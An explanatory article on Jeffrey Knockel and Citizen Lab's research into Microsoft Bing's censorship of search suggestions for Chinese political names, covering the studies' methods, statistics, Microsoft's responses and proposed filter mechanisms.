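# Jeffrey Knockel's research on censorship in Microsoft Bing and Chinese search engines

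## Bing in China and the questions Knockel set out to test

Jeffrey Knockel is a computer scientist who studies how internet companies censor and monitor their users, often by testing their products from the outside. Bowdoin College's *Jeffrey Knockel* page lists Knockel as an Assistant Professor of Computer Science, and the Citizen Lab's *People* page lists Knockel as a senior research fellow. The Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy, founded and directed by the political scientist Ronald Deibert. Its computer scientists, lawyers and political scientists work on human rights and security issues involving information technology.

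Knockel earned four degrees at the University of New Mexico and came to the Citizen Lab on a fellowship while a doctoral student. Knockel defended a dissertation in 2017 and was still a senior research associate at the Lab in early 2025. According to the Bowdoin page, the work is motivated by the conviction that companies should answer for every violation of a user's rights. This is a campaigner's premise and it influences what the studies recommend, but the soundness of their measurements has to be judged separately.

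Two of those studies, both published by Citizen Lab, concern search engines. *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), by Knockel and Lotus Ruan, found that Microsoft Bing withheld search suggestions for politically sensitive Chinese names from users in the United States and Canada. *Missing Links* (2023), by Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks, compared eight search platforms available in China and found that Bing's political and religious censorship rules were broader than those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine.

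### How suggestions arise, and why China polices them

An autosuggestion is a completed query that a search engine offers while the user is still typing. The engine draws its suggestions mainly from its own logs, showing a few of the queries that earlier users typed most often after the same opening letters. If enough people type a query, others will see it, which is why Google has struggled for years to keep hate speech out of its suggestions. A suggestion can also inform someone who never clicks on it, since the completed phrase may already contain an answer or an allegation.

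Search suggestions come from users' input, so Chinese law requires companies in China to moderate them like any other user content. Baidu moderates its suggestions. When Knockel and Ruan typed "xi" and a space, Baidu's suggestions left out Xi Jinping, China's leader, and when they typed "xi jin", Baidu offered no suggestions.

The obligation rests on a general principle of Chinese internet regulation, known as intermediary liability or "self-discipline". The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security hold a platform responsible for what appears on it, whoever wrote it. A company that filters too little risks fines or the loss of its business licence. The regulator's rules for search engines took effect on 1 August 2016, and China Justice Observer's *Administrative Regulations on Internet Information Search Services* (2016) lists them as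 valid. Article 7 forbids search providers to supply prohibited content in links, abstracts, related searches, search suggestions and similar forms. Mok's summary (2016), *Provisions for the Administration of Internet Information Search Services*, translates the Chinese term for search suggestions literally as "associative words", while DigiChina's *Internet Information Search Services Management Regulations* translates it less clearly as "keywords". Under Article 8, a provider that finds plainly prohibited material in its results must stop showing it, keep records and report it to the authorities.

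The published rules name broad categories of content. A 1997 regulation prohibits "injuring the reputation of state organs", and provisions from 2020 tell content producers to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". Each company has to work out for itself which strings of characters an official would object to, and outsiders cannot read the resulting list. The government also publishes counts of complaints by platform. Of 166 million reports of prohibited content in 2021, about 53 million concerned the microblogging site Weibo and 26 million concerned Baidu. The Citizen Lab team interprets these counts as a way of shaming companies that comply poorly. Companies therefore have more incentive to block too much than too little.

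Search engines matter to this system because they can censor more selectively and less visibly than China's national firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so the firewall can usually only block or allow an entire site, while a search engine can drop a site from the results of some queries and keep it for others. The firewall also shows users a connection error, whereas a filtered results page gives no sign that anything is missing.

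### Bing's position in China

Microsoft entered China in 1992, launched Bing's predecessor MSN Search in 1998 and adopted the name Bing in 2009. It has censored Bing's results in China since then. Google left China in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google had overreacted, according to *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

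Google's departure left Bing as "the only major foreign search engine available in China", according to *Microsoft's Bing suspends auto suggest function in China at govt's behest*, a Reuters story in Business Standard. The Russian engine Yandex is also used there, with 4.78% of the market according to Market Me China's *Baidu search engine market share in China Jul 2025*.

In January 2019 Bing became unreachable in China, and Microsoft confirmed the block to Fortune (2019). Bloomberg's sources, whom Fortune cites, attributed it to a technical mistake, not censorship. In December 2021 Microsoft announced that a "relevant government agency" had required it to suspend autosuggestions in China for 30 days. Microsoft posted the notice on the messaging platform WeChat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s Bing told by China to suspend auto-suggest search feature*, and on Bing's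 Chinese site, and gave no reason in either place. A second suspension, of seven days, followed in March 2022. Free Malaysia Today's *China requires Microsoft’s Bing to suspend auto-suggest feature* (2022) describes it in the context of a wider crackdown on technology platforms and algorithms, but the agency's complaint never became public.

Because Bing publishes figures on how often people search for a phrase, Knockel and Ruan could use the 30-day shutdown as an unplanned experiment, comparing searches in China with and without suggestions. For harmless words such as "onion" and "durian", the longer suggested phrases lost the most traffic, presumably because few people type them unprompted. The result was starker for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned. Bing's suggestions for it in China had included "Falun Gong dangers" and "When was the Falun Gong cult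 banned?", and Bing recorded no searches for the suggested phrases during the four weeks of the shutdown. Bing's figures for these phrases were erratic at other times too, and Knockel and Ruan present the comparison as an illustration, without a statistical test. Still, it is decent evidence that some suggestions prompt searches that people would not otherwise make.

Bing's share of the Chinese market has grown since then, but it is hard to say by how much. Knockel and Ruan gave it as 6.7% in March 2022, close to its 6.6% in the United States. Two years later, Neowin's *New report claims to have info on Microsoft's censorship of Bing* cited a figure of 16.46% from StatCounter, a web-traffic measurement firm. The marketing agency The Egg, also using StatCounter, reported that Bing's share fell from 37.74% in December 2024 to 15.97% in November 2025. Market Me China put it at 19.23% in July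 2025, with Bing and Baidu almost level on desktop computers at about 33% each. Swings this large within a year are probably due in part to how market share is measured. Microsoft claims a twelvefold rise in Chinese users over five years, according to TMTPost's *Bing Overtakes Google in China's PC Search Market*. In the estimates for 2024 and 2025, Bing ranks second to Baidu overall.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Elite Asia's business guide, *Top 10 Chinese Search Engines Every Business Needs to Know*, puts Baidu's share at 58.23% in January and still lists Bing among the engines in use. Microsoft as a whole has been shrinking in China. It closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in August 2026. One company insider told Reuters that Microsoft considered leaving the country in 2023 but has no current plan to do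 so. Microsoft said in 2024 that China accounted for only 1.5% of its global revenue.

### Two earlier disputes over filtering abroad

Twice before Knockel's first study, people outside China had found signs that Bing's filtering in China extended beyond the country's borders.

In February 2014 GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship, reported that Bing gave skewed results for Chinese-language searches made outside China, including searches for the Dalai Lama's name in Chinese. Microsoft denied applying Chinese legal requirements to searches abroad. It said a system error had triggered a false notice that results had been removed, but the results themselves "are and were unaltered outside of China". GreatFire replied in *No error here*, which quotes Microsoft's statement and disputes it nearly line by line. Before publishing its findings, GreatFire had asked Microsoft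 whether a technical mistake could explain them, and Microsoft had declined to comment.

The reply relies on tests by the *Guardian*, which searched for Bo Xilai, a senior politician then serving a life sentence for corruption. In Chinese, Bing put Baidu's own encyclopedia first and showed no Western news reports on the first page. In English, it listed Wikipedia first, then stories from the *New York Times*, the BBC and the *Financial Times*. That contrast proves little, since a query in Chinese should favour pages in Chinese. The newspaper's comparison with Google is more useful because it used the same Chinese query, for which Google listed Wikipedia and then articles from outlets including the BBC and Voice of America. But two engines can rank the same pages differently for reasons other than censorship. GreatFire's better evidence was a search term that it described as completely censored,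 for which Bing displayed a notice that Chinese law had required it to remove the results. Microsoft's explanation accounts for the notice but not for missing results, if they really were missing.

Microsoft conceded one point. The homepage of FreeWeibo, GreatFire's own site, had been absent from Bing's results, and Microsoft said it had at some point marked the page as low-quality or adult content. On review it found the page acceptable. GreatFire objected that the page stayed hidden even with the adult filter off, and that major news organisations linked to it. The dispute ended with neither side changing its account and no test that could settle it.

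The facts of the second incident are less open to dispute. On 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in Beijing, Bing returned no images for "tank man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks. Engadget's *Microsoft says it blocked Tiananmen Square searches outside China due to 'error'* lists the United States, France and Singapore among the countries affected. DuckDuckGo, a smaller engine that licenses results from Microsoft, had the same problem, while Google showed many pictures, according to The Business Standard's *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images*. After reporters alerted Microsoft, the company blamed "an accidental human error", and the photographs were back within hours. Microsoft did not explain what the error was or how it had happened, the Associated Press noted in a story carried by WTOP (2021). A former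 employee told Reuters that a significant share of the people working on Bing were based in China, which prompted speculation about the cause but did not establish it.

A fuller explanation came almost three years later. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024) cites three people familiar with the matter, and according to Neowin's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Microsoft had accidentally applied its blacklist for China to the entire world. This fits the phrase "human error" but is more specific. It implies that Bing kept a separate list for China and that a mistake in setting where it applied could impose it on everyone. But if the whole list had been applied worldwide, many other searches should have failed that day, and the coverage centred on one. Yang and Ng (2024), in *Why Searches On Microsoft's Bing Look Different in China*, describe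 the blacklist as a collection of websites, words and phrases on many topics besides politics.

Microsoft's head of communications, Frank Shaw, defended the company's filtering in China to Bloomberg. He said Microsoft removes a result only in response to "a narrow legal order" that it believes is binding, and regularly contests orders it thinks are improper. He also said that leaving the market would cut people off from the information Bing still gives them.

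### Two measurement problems

Both disputes began when someone noticed that something was missing, and ended with only Microsoft's account of the cause. Knockel and colleagues needed tests whose results did not depend on that account. Search suggestions and search results each posed a different problem for such tests.

Censorship of search suggestions is hard to detect because it is normal for a search to produce none. If a user types a dissident's full name and Bing suggests nothing, a filter may have removed the suggestions, or hardly anyone may search for that name, leaving Bing with nothing in its logs to suggest. Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of how often people in the same part of the world search for the name on Bing. Even a popular name could lack suggestions because of a glitch, so one example is not enough. The test has to cover thousands of names, chosen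 without regard to politics, and check whether the names of politically sensitive people lack suggestions more often than chance would explain.

Search results raise the same ambiguity when a platform censors opaquely, leaving out matches without telling the user. (Some platforms censor transparently and return a distinct notice or signal.) Early comparisons of search engines in China could not resolve this ambiguity. In 2006, Reporters Without Borders tested six keywords by hand, and Human Rights Watch tested 25 keywords and 25 web addresses. A 2008 Citizen Lab study tested 60 keywords. *Missing Links* points out that the 2008 study's method still could not distinguish a censored query from one that had no results to begin with, and that the researchers had picked all the keywords themselves, so they could find censorship only where they already expected it.

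A researcher can correctly observe that a word is censored and still misidentify the rule behind it. After Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau had a heated public exchange in 2022, the journalist Wenhao Ma discovered that Weibo was censoring searches for Trudeau's name, his Chinese nickname "little potato", and the English word "potato". Weibo blocked the English word because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana, not because of Trudeau. This is collateral censorship, the blocking of harmless text because it contains a string that a rule aims at something else. Anyone who counts blocked words without isolating the string responsible will mistake it for political censorship. Even a correct count of rules doesn't show which company censors more, because one rule against any mention of a leader removes more content than a hundred rules against particular jokes about that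 leader. A fair comparison needs the exact text that triggers each rule and an estimate of how much of the web the rule removes.

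## Testing whether Bing withheld Chinese political names in North America

Knockel and Ruan needed thousands of names that nobody had picked for their politics, so they took them from Wikipedia. They tested people's names because these, unlike abstract topics, come in ready-made lists. They collected every English Wikipedia article title that consisted only of English letters and spaces, if the article had at least 1,000 views in September 2021 and the summary box for a person or an officeholder. That gave 97,698 names. Similar rules for Chinese Wikipedia gave 7,186 names in simplified Chinese characters. The English-letter list includes many Chinese people, usually in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese words in Latin letters, so the same person can be on both lists, as "Xi Jinping" and as "习近平".

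### From missing suggestions to a count

For each name they sent Bing three queries. For Xi Jinping these were:

- "Xi Jinpin", the name without its last letter
- "Xi Jinping", the full name
- "Xi Jinping ", the full name followed by a space

Citizen Lab called a name suggestionless only if it appeared in none of the suggestions for the three queries. With Bing set to the United States and English, the first two queries for Jeff Widener, a photographer famous for pictures of the Tiananmen protests, produced no suggestions. The third produced several, including "jeff widener photography", so his name did not qualify. Typing more should normally narrow the suggestions, so Citizen Lab treats this reversal as a sign of filtering that the test missed.

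Bing's suggestions also depend on the locale, meaning the combination of region setting, language setting and whether the user's network address is inside mainland China. Between 10 and 17 December 2021, Knockel and Ruan tested the American, Canadian and mainland Chinese regions from a machine in Toronto. They tested the Chinese region again through a server in Shaoxing, in eastern China. They did not test from inside the United States, so the "American" results come from Toronto with the region set to the United States. This probably matters little, because they knew of no way that the network address affected filtering, apart from whether it was in mainland China.

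Most names without suggestions are obscure. To exclude those, Knockel and Ruan looked up each name's impressions, Bing's count of how often people in a region had searched for it. They counted a name without suggestions as censored if it had at least 35 impressions in the previous six months. In the US English locale, 374 Chinese-character names had no suggestions, and 32 met the threshold. The table uses figures from Citizen Lab's report to show the names counted as censored in each locale. "Political" is short for the report's category "Chinese political", which covers past and present Communist Party leaders, dissidents, activists and religious figures.

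| Network address, region and language | Chinese-character names | Of these, political | English-letter names | Of these, political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese region, domestic version | 146 | 119 | – | – |
| China, Chinese region, international version | 142 | 110 | 162 | 8 |
| Toronto, Chinese region, domestic version | 73 | 63 | – | – |
| Toronto, Chinese region, international version | 59 | 49 | 159 | 6 |
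| Toronto, US region, English | 32 | 30 | 641 | 11 |
| Toronto, US region, Chinese | 33 | 5 | 623 | 4 |
| Toronto, Canadian region, English | 39 | 30 | 452 | 1 |
| Toronto, Canadian region, Chinese | 47 | 39 | 575 | 3 |

The totals do not show where Bing filters most. A name is counted only if it has at least 35 searches, so a region with more Bing users will yield more names even if the filter is identical. The English-letter column has about four times as many names for US English as for the Chinese region, but it is very unlikely that Bing is stricter in the United States.

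The shares within each locale are more informative, but they support the study's headline finding less consistently. In the US region, 30 of 32 Chinese-character names were political when the language was set to English. Only 5 of 33 were political when it was set to Chinese, and 18 were related to eroticism. The evidence for English-letter names in Canada is also limited, with one political name in the English locale and three in the Chinese one. Knockel and Ruan tested significance only for the US English locale, which they presumed to be the most common in North America.

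### Could chance explain the pattern?

Thirty of the 32 names were political, but that might only reflect what people read about on Wikipedia and search for on Bing. To check this, Knockel and Ruan randomly drew 120 comparison names from those that did have suggestions and had passed the same thresholds for Wikipedia views and Bing searches. If Bing's suggestions fail at random, the political share should be about the same in both groups. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, gives the probability (p) that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

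Among Chinese-character names, 30 of the 32 counted as censored were political (93.8%), compared with 11 of the 120 in the comparison group (9.2%). The test gives p = 2.61 × 10^-20. Citizen Lab remarks of a similarly small p-value, from a test across all categories, that a typing error in the report is a more likely explanation than chance.

The same test on all English-letter names was inconclusive. Of the 641 names counted as censored, 11 were political, as was 1 of the 120 in the comparison group (p = 0.412). The test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference because the two groups together contained only 12 political names. Even if all 12 had been among the 641, p would have been about 0.13. A much larger comparison group might have given a clearer answer.

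Eight of the 11 political names were in pinyin, and Bing might be bad at suggesting pinyin names, whoever they belong to. To account for this, Knockel and Ruan checked those eight, the only pinyin names among the 641, against 120 randomly chosen pinyin names that did have suggestions. All eight were political, compared with 18 of the 120.

The p value can be worked out by hand. The two groups contain 128 names, of which 26 are political. Suppose that Bing had withheld eight of the 128 at random. The chance that the first is political is 26/128. If it is, 25 political names remain among 127, so the chance for the second is 25/127, and so on down to the eighth:

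p = 26/128 × 25/127 × 24/126 × 23/125 × 22/124 × 21/123 × 20/122 × 19/121 ≈ 1.09 × 10^-6

That product is a little more than one in a million, and it is the whole p value because no outcome is more extreme than eight out of eight. The result rules out the explanation that Bing just handles pinyin badly, because a general weakness with pinyin would also have affected the names of singers, actors and historical figures, who made up most of the comparison group.

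Ordinary moderation is another possible explanation, because search engines withhold suggestions for many reasons. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) reports that Google offered no completions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups tested, while Baidu offered none for two. The 2022 data give little support to the idea that Bing was similarly avoiding suggestions about politicians in general. Politicians from other countries made up 1.9% of the English-letter names counted as censored and 8.3% of the comparison group. Nearly all of those politicians counted as censored appear to have been included because their names contained a word such as "Dick" or resembled a more famous name.

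Suggestions also differ between countries for reasons other than censorship. Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, collected Google's suggestions for 793 politicians from ten European countries. In June 2019, after German chancellor Angela Merkel visibly trembled at a public event, Google suggested searches about her health in Germany and France but not in Portugal or in Dutch-language searches in Belgium. Knockel and Ruan's case therefore depends on the proportions rather than on any one name.

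### A misread percentage

The 93.8% figure is the share of censored names in Chinese characters that were political. Vice misreported it as the share of Chinese political names in Chinese characters that "were censored from the United States". That share cannot be calculated from the published table, because the 120 comparison names are a sample from a pool of unstated size. If that pool held 1,000 names, for example, about 92 of them would be political, and the 30 censored political names would be roughly a quarter of all the political names. Knockel and Ruan point out that Bing did not censor many politically sensitive names.

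The same article says that the researchers did not find similar levels of censorship for English-letter names. The political share was far lower for those names, but the statement leaves out the pinyin test. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians* correctly gives the comparison as 93.8% versus 9.2%.

### The threshold and the categories

The choice of 35 impressions as the cut-off is the most questionable step in the study. Knockel and Ruan chose it by looking at the names. Above 35, names without suggestions tended to fall into recognisable groups such as eroticism, misinformation or Chinese politics, while below it there was more often no evident reason for the missing suggestions. This is partly circular, because the political names found above the cut-off were part of the reason for choosing it. The p values are valid only if the cut-off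 was set without reference to the data, so they should not be taken literally.

Still, the threshold selects names only by popularity, and the comparison names had to pass it too. For random failures to produce 30 political names out of 32, political names would have to be far more popular than the rest, and then they would have filled the comparison group as well. Repeating the test with several thresholds would have been an easy way to check this.

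The categories have a similar problem. Knockel and Ruan created them by reading the names counted as censored, then sorted the comparison names into them, and they do not describe any blind coding. The effect is obvious in the eroticism category, which includes burlesque dancers, drag queens and victims of leaked nude photographs because those were among the people whose names Bing withheld. The Chinese politics category is less susceptible, since a former president such as Hu Jintao is political on any definition. Even if ten of the 30 political names belonged elsewhere, the p-value would still be around one in a billion.

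The pinyin result is based on only eight names, so it is more sensitive to how names were classified. Citizen Lab counts 653 English-letter names as censored in US English but sorts only 641 into categories, without explaining the other 12. The researchers may have found no motive for censoring those names. If all 12 were non-political pinyin names, which is unlikely, the result would become 8 of 20 against 18 of 120, and p would rise to about 0.01. That would still be evidence against chance, but much weaker. Citizen Lab published the names it counted as censored in each locale, so others can check the classification.

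### Leaders, dissidents and people called Dick

Most of the political names in Chinese characters belonged to Chinese Communist Party leaders. In both the US and Canadian English locales, the most searched name was Zhang Gaoli, a retired vice premier whom the tennis player Peng Shuai had accused of sexual assault in November 2021. The US list also included the former presidents Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, and Zhao Ziyang, a former Party leader. The Canadian list included Chen Duxiu and Li Dazhao, who helped found the Party in 1921. Even the names of leaders whom official media praise daily may be hidden because suggestions can attach a scandal or a joke to them.

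The 11 political names in English letters were more varied:

- **Leaders:** Xi Jinping, Jiang Zemin and the former vice president Li Yuanchao.
- **Tiananmen:** "Tank Man" and the student leader Chai Ling.
- **Critics and activists:** the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and the Uyghur activist Rebiya Kadeer.
- **Religious figures:** Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, and Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, whom the Dalai Lama recognised as the Panchen Lama, a senior figure in Tibetan Buddhism.
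- **Covid-19:** Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about early infections.

A policy unrelated to China would probably not pick out this group of names. In informal checks in the same locale, Bing also withheld suggestions for "falun" and "tiananmen", and 4 June stood out in a later test of calendar dates.

Politics was nevertheless a small part of what Bing withheld in English letters. Of the 641 names withheld in US English, 433 fell under eroticism, notably those of pornographic performers. Ordinary filtering of sexual content can explain these omissions without Chinese censorship. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) describes "algorithmic and manual interventions" that keep potentially harmful or offensive content out of suggestions while leaving users free to type any query. Such filtering can also have political effects, as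 when Bing withheld the name of Ilona Staller, a former pornographic actress who went into Italian politics, in every region tested.

Another 160 names were cases of collateral censorship, like Weibo's block on "potato". The most common trigger was "Dick", which stopped Bing from showing suggestions for Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke, and "XXX" had the same effect for the rapper XXXTentacion. The list is ordered by how often people searched for each name, not by how heavily Bing filtered it, although Windows Central called Van Dyke's the "sixth-most censored name".

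Ten more names were missing because Bing showed suggestions for much better-known people with similar names, not because it filtered them. For example, Bing replaced suggestions for the actor Gordon Ramsey with those for the chef Gordon Ramsay, but the actor reappeared when the researchers typed "Gordon Ramsey actor". The label "counted as censored" therefore includes some names that Bing did not censor. Knockel and Ruan could identify these names individually among those with that label but not in the comparison group, so for the significance tests they classified these people, and the collateral cases, by occupation.

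### Windows, Edge and DuckDuckGo

People who never visit Bing's website can still receive its suggestions through the search box in the Windows Start menu, which many people use to find programs and files on their computers. On Windows 10 and 11, these suggestions depended on the computer's region setting. Typing "xi j" brought up suggestions from Bing when the region was set to Canada, but not when it was set to the United States.

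Microsoft's Edge browser picks a region from the user's network address, and Knockel and Ruan found no setting to change it. In the Canadian English locale, Edge offered no suggestions containing Xi Jinping's name in Chinese characters.

DuckDuckGo takes suggestion data from Bing. The researchers, browsing from Canada with DuckDuckGo's default setting of "All regions", typed "xi" and a space and received no suggestions. When they chose the United States or Canada, the suggestions appeared to match Bing's for that country. They tried only a few queries, enough to show that suggestions missing from Bing could also be missing from DuckDuckGo, but not how many names were affected.

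Kamyl Bazbaz, a DuckDuckGo spokesperson, told Vice that the company's policy was to "not actively censor anything unless legally required to do so". Bazbaz said DuckDuckGo had no assets in China and no relationship with its government, and that China had blocked the site since 2014 because it did not censor. Bazbaz added that the company would work to fix autofill if it was not working properly. The reply is compatible with the finding, since a company can pass on a supplier's filtered suggestions without filtering anything itself.

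### Do missing suggestions matter?

The 2021 shutdown in China was one indication that suggestions prompt searches, and an oddity in Bing's American suggestions was another. In December 2021, typing "hillary clinton" produced only suggestions with a punctuation mark after the name, such as "hillary clinton-age" and "hillary clinton/age". Knockel and Ruan suspect that a badly written filter removed the name except when certain punctuation followed it. They could not say why anyone would filter Clinton's name.

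Few people would type a hyphen there unprompted, so searches for the hyphenated phrase mostly reveal clicks on the suggestion. From October 2021 to April 2022 Citizen Lab found these counts in Bing's data:

| Query | Searches |
|---|---|
| hillary clinton-age | 13,710 |
| hillary clinton age | 10,212 |
| hillary clinton's age | 1,637 |
| hillary clinton/age | 51 |

The unnatural phrase had more searches than the natural one. The same happened on a smaller scale with the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, for whom "alex jones-youtube" had 150 searches and "alex jones youtube" had 20. A suggestion does not guarantee clicks, however. Bing also suggested the version with a slash, but placed it last in a list of eight. The hyphenated version was first and the version with an apostrophe was second, although Citizen Lab's table of counts marks the latter as not suggested.

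These figures show that suggestions steer people towards particular wordings, but not that they change what people want to know, since most of those who clicked on "hillary clinton-age" may have wanted Clinton's age anyway. Pradel and colleagues note that people use suggestions mainly to save typing or when they are less sure what they are looking for. If Bing withholds a name, people who use suggestions to save typing have to type a few more characters. The omission matters more to people who are less sure what they are looking for, because they may never think of the query themselves.

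If suggestions lead people to search for a name, a withheld name has to reach the 35-impression threshold without that help, so the test is likely to miss some of the less popular names that Bing filtered.

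## Microsoft's reply and the possible causes

On 10 May 2022 Citizen Lab wrote to Microsoft with questions about censorship on Bing and promised to publish the answer in full. Microsoft replied by email on 17 May. The next day Knockel and Ruan tested Bing again, this time with calendar dates, and on 19 May they published the study along with the letter, Microsoft's reply, and their comments on that reply.

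Judging by those comments, Microsoft made two main points in the email: it could no longer reproduce some of the December findings, and it had found and fixed a misconfiguration. The company gave a fuller version to Joseph Cox, who covered the study for Vice's technology site, Motherboard. It said that a "technical error" had kept "some valid autosuggest terms" from "a small number of users", and that it had tried "multiple scenarios" without reproducing Citizen Lab's other examples. It added that suggestions depend largely on the query and on what other people nearby search for, and that a missing suggestion therefore does not prove that Bing blocked anything. Microsoft did not answer Cox's question about why Bing made no suggestions for certain politically sensitive Chinese names in the United States.

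Microsoft may have conceded more to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to CNET's *Microsoft's Bing Applied China's Political Censorship to Some North American Searches* (2022), it told the newspaper that the error had exposed people outside China to settings meant for that country. This is CNET's paraphrase, and the words it quotes from Microsoft do not mention China. If the paraphrase is accurate, Microsoft accepted the core of the finding and disputed only its size and duration.

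### How Microsoft's claims hold up

Microsoft is right that a missing suggestion does not prove that any one name was censored, but Knockel and Ruan base their case on the proportion of political names, which Microsoft does not address in its statement.

The explanation based on local searches has a similar weakness. In the US and Canadian English locales, Bing offered no suggestions for "法轮功", the Chinese name of Falun Gong. Google in Canada offered ten, including "What is Falun Gong" and "Falun Gong self-immolation". As Citizen Lab warns, the two companies have different users and algorithms, but it seems unlikely that Bing's users had no interest in the subject.

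Microsoft's phrase "a small number of users" is harder to judge, because Citizen Lab counted names rather than users. The omissions depended on region and language settings, so anyone who typed the same name into Bing in US English would probably have seen the same result. The phrase could still be accurate if Microsoft meant the few people who typed such names, or if it had fixed a narrower fault than the one Citizen Lab measured.

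Microsoft's claim that it could not reproduce the other examples is credible, because Citizen Lab also found that the political names Bing withheld changed over time in every region. Citizen Lab took its main measurements within a single week for this reason. Knockel told Cox that the changes did not always reduce censorship. He welcomed the repair but said that, apart from these fluctuations, he knew of no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor such suggestions outside China.

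### Testing every day of the year

The calendar test partly supports Knockel's reply. The researchers had noticed that Bing withheld suggestions for "june fourth", the date of the Tiananmen massacre, and wanted to know whether it did the same for other dates. On 18 May, a day after Microsoft's email, they tested all 366 dates, written out as "january first", "january second" and so on. For each date, they sent the same three kinds of query as they had for the names.

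In the US English locale, "june fourth" was the only date with queries that produced no suggestions of any kind. This happened for two of its three queries. The international version of Bing's Chinese site, tested from North America, gave the same result.

In the Canadian English locale, every query produced suggestions, and every date appeared in at least one of its three sets. "june fourth" was missing from the suggestions for "june fourt" but appeared for the other two queries. The only other omission was 24 July, which was missing for one query. The researchers knew of no Chinese political significance to that date.

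The test rules out a general weakness with dates spelled out in words, because the other 365 dates did not have the problem in the United States. It also shows that some political filtering remained there after Microsoft's repair. It does not show how much Microsoft had repaired, which would have required repeating the December test of names, and the researchers did not report doing so. The Canadian result is not a sign of improvement either, because in December only one political name in English letters counted as censored in the Canadian English locale.

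Citizen Lab's page of reports on Bing lists only the 2022 study and the 2023 comparison of search platforms. Neither repeats the test of names after Microsoft's repair, so the Lab has no later figure for how many of those names Bing withholds in North America. A retest would not be a large project, since the lists of names are public and the original measurements took a week.

### A filter that missed the apostrophe

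Bing's odder suggestions give some idea of how the names disappeared. In October 2021, typing "president xi" and a space in the US English locale brought up the misspelling "president xi jing" and the possessive "president xi jinping's", but not "president xi jinping". In May 2022 the researchers typed "mr xi j" and again got only misspellings and versions with an apostrophe. A shortage of searches can hardly explain this, because Bing would need to have enough data to suggest a misspelling of the president's name but too little to suggest the name itself.

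Citizen Lab thinks that Bing works roughly like this:

1. It retrieves a limited number of candidate suggestions, more than the eight it can display.
2. It deletes the candidates that match certain forbidden patterns.
3. It displays up to eight of those that remain.

When someone types "xi", many of the candidate suggestions are unrelated to Xi Jinping, so Bing can remove the ones that name him and still show eight. Once they type "xi j", every candidate contains his name, so Bing has none left to show.

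Bing suggested Hillary Clinton's name only with punctuation after it. To explain this, the researchers sketched a filter pattern that matches her name when a space or the end of the text follows. An apostrophe is neither, so "hillary clinton's age" gets through. A similar pattern for Xi Jinping would delete "xi jinping" but miss "xi jinping's". It would also explain why typing his full name produced no suggestions until the user added an apostrophe, because possessive phrases were probably too rare to be among the candidates Bing retrieved for the bare name.

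When the researchers typed "hillary clinton" followed by a space, Bing returned ordinary suggestions. The same thing happened with the name of Jeff Widener, the Tiananmen photographer. If Bing checked only the candidate suggestions, it should have deleted "hillary clinton age" with or without the space. So the filter must also depend in some way on what the user has typed, or Bing must have more than one filter. Citizen Lab calls its proposed mechanism speculative and knew of no test that could confirm it.

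Even if a filter were confirmed, the motive for it would still be unknown, because Clinton's name showed the same traces as Xi's and no one has suggested that Beijing wanted Clinton's name hidden.

### American suggestions that resemble Chinese ones

Knockel and Ruan compared 41 locales, covering every region in Microsoft's documentation, to find out where else Bing behaved as it did in the United States. They used the 1,178 names in English letters and 342 in Chinese characters that had counted as censored in at least one of the earlier locales.

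To measure how much two locales differ, the researchers compared the ordered lists of up to eight suggestions that Bing returns for each name. They used the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other. A change means adding, removing or replacing a suggestion, or swapping two neighbours. If one locale offers A, B, C and another offers B, A, C, one swap makes them match, so the distance is 1. If another locale offers only C, its distance from the first is 2, because two suggestions have to be removed. The researchers added up the distances for all the names to get the distance between two locales, then used a clustering program to group the locales that were closest together.

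Most of the groups followed geography and language, as expected, but the United States did not. For names in English letters, it grouped with the international version of Bing's Chinese site, far from every other locale. For names in Chinese characters, it grouped with both the domestic and international Chinese versions as they appear from outside China. When accessed from inside China, those two versions formed a separate group.

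The overlap is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that local users' searches shape suggestions, since Americans and users of Bing's Chinese site presumably search for different things. Citizen Lab infers that the two regions share a source of data. The overlap in English-letter names could be innocent, because Microsoft may have built the international Chinese version, an English-language service for users in China, as a thin layer over the American one. But in that case American suggestions should have appeared in China, and it is unclear how Chinese censorship would have reached the United States. Citizen Lab has no explanation for the overlap in Chinese-character names.

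The distance measure treats two empty lists as a perfect match, which weakens the inference somewhat. The researchers tested only names that Bing had already withheld somewhere, so two locales that withhold the same names will look alike even if they share no data. Citizen Lab says the United States and China had many actual suggestions in common, but it does not separate these from the shared empty lists.

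Canada's results are harder to reconcile with the shared-data theory. In December, 30 political names in Chinese characters counted as censored in its English locale, the same number as in the American one. Yet Canada's suggestions grouped with those of other countries outside East Asia, not with China's. Evidently, political names could be missing even where Bing's suggestions did not closely resemble those in its Chinese versions.

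### Four explanations, and a simpler one

Citizen Lab considered whether the filtering reflected the habits of Bing's staff in China. Developers used to Chinese rules might think it proper to apply them everywhere, or might not notice when the rules were applied elsewhere by accident. Something similar happened at TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, had moderators remove videos about Tiananmen and Falun Gong even though the app does not operate in China. Journalists found ByteDance's instructions, but nobody has produced equivalent instructions at Microsoft, and the staff's location is not evidence of what they did.

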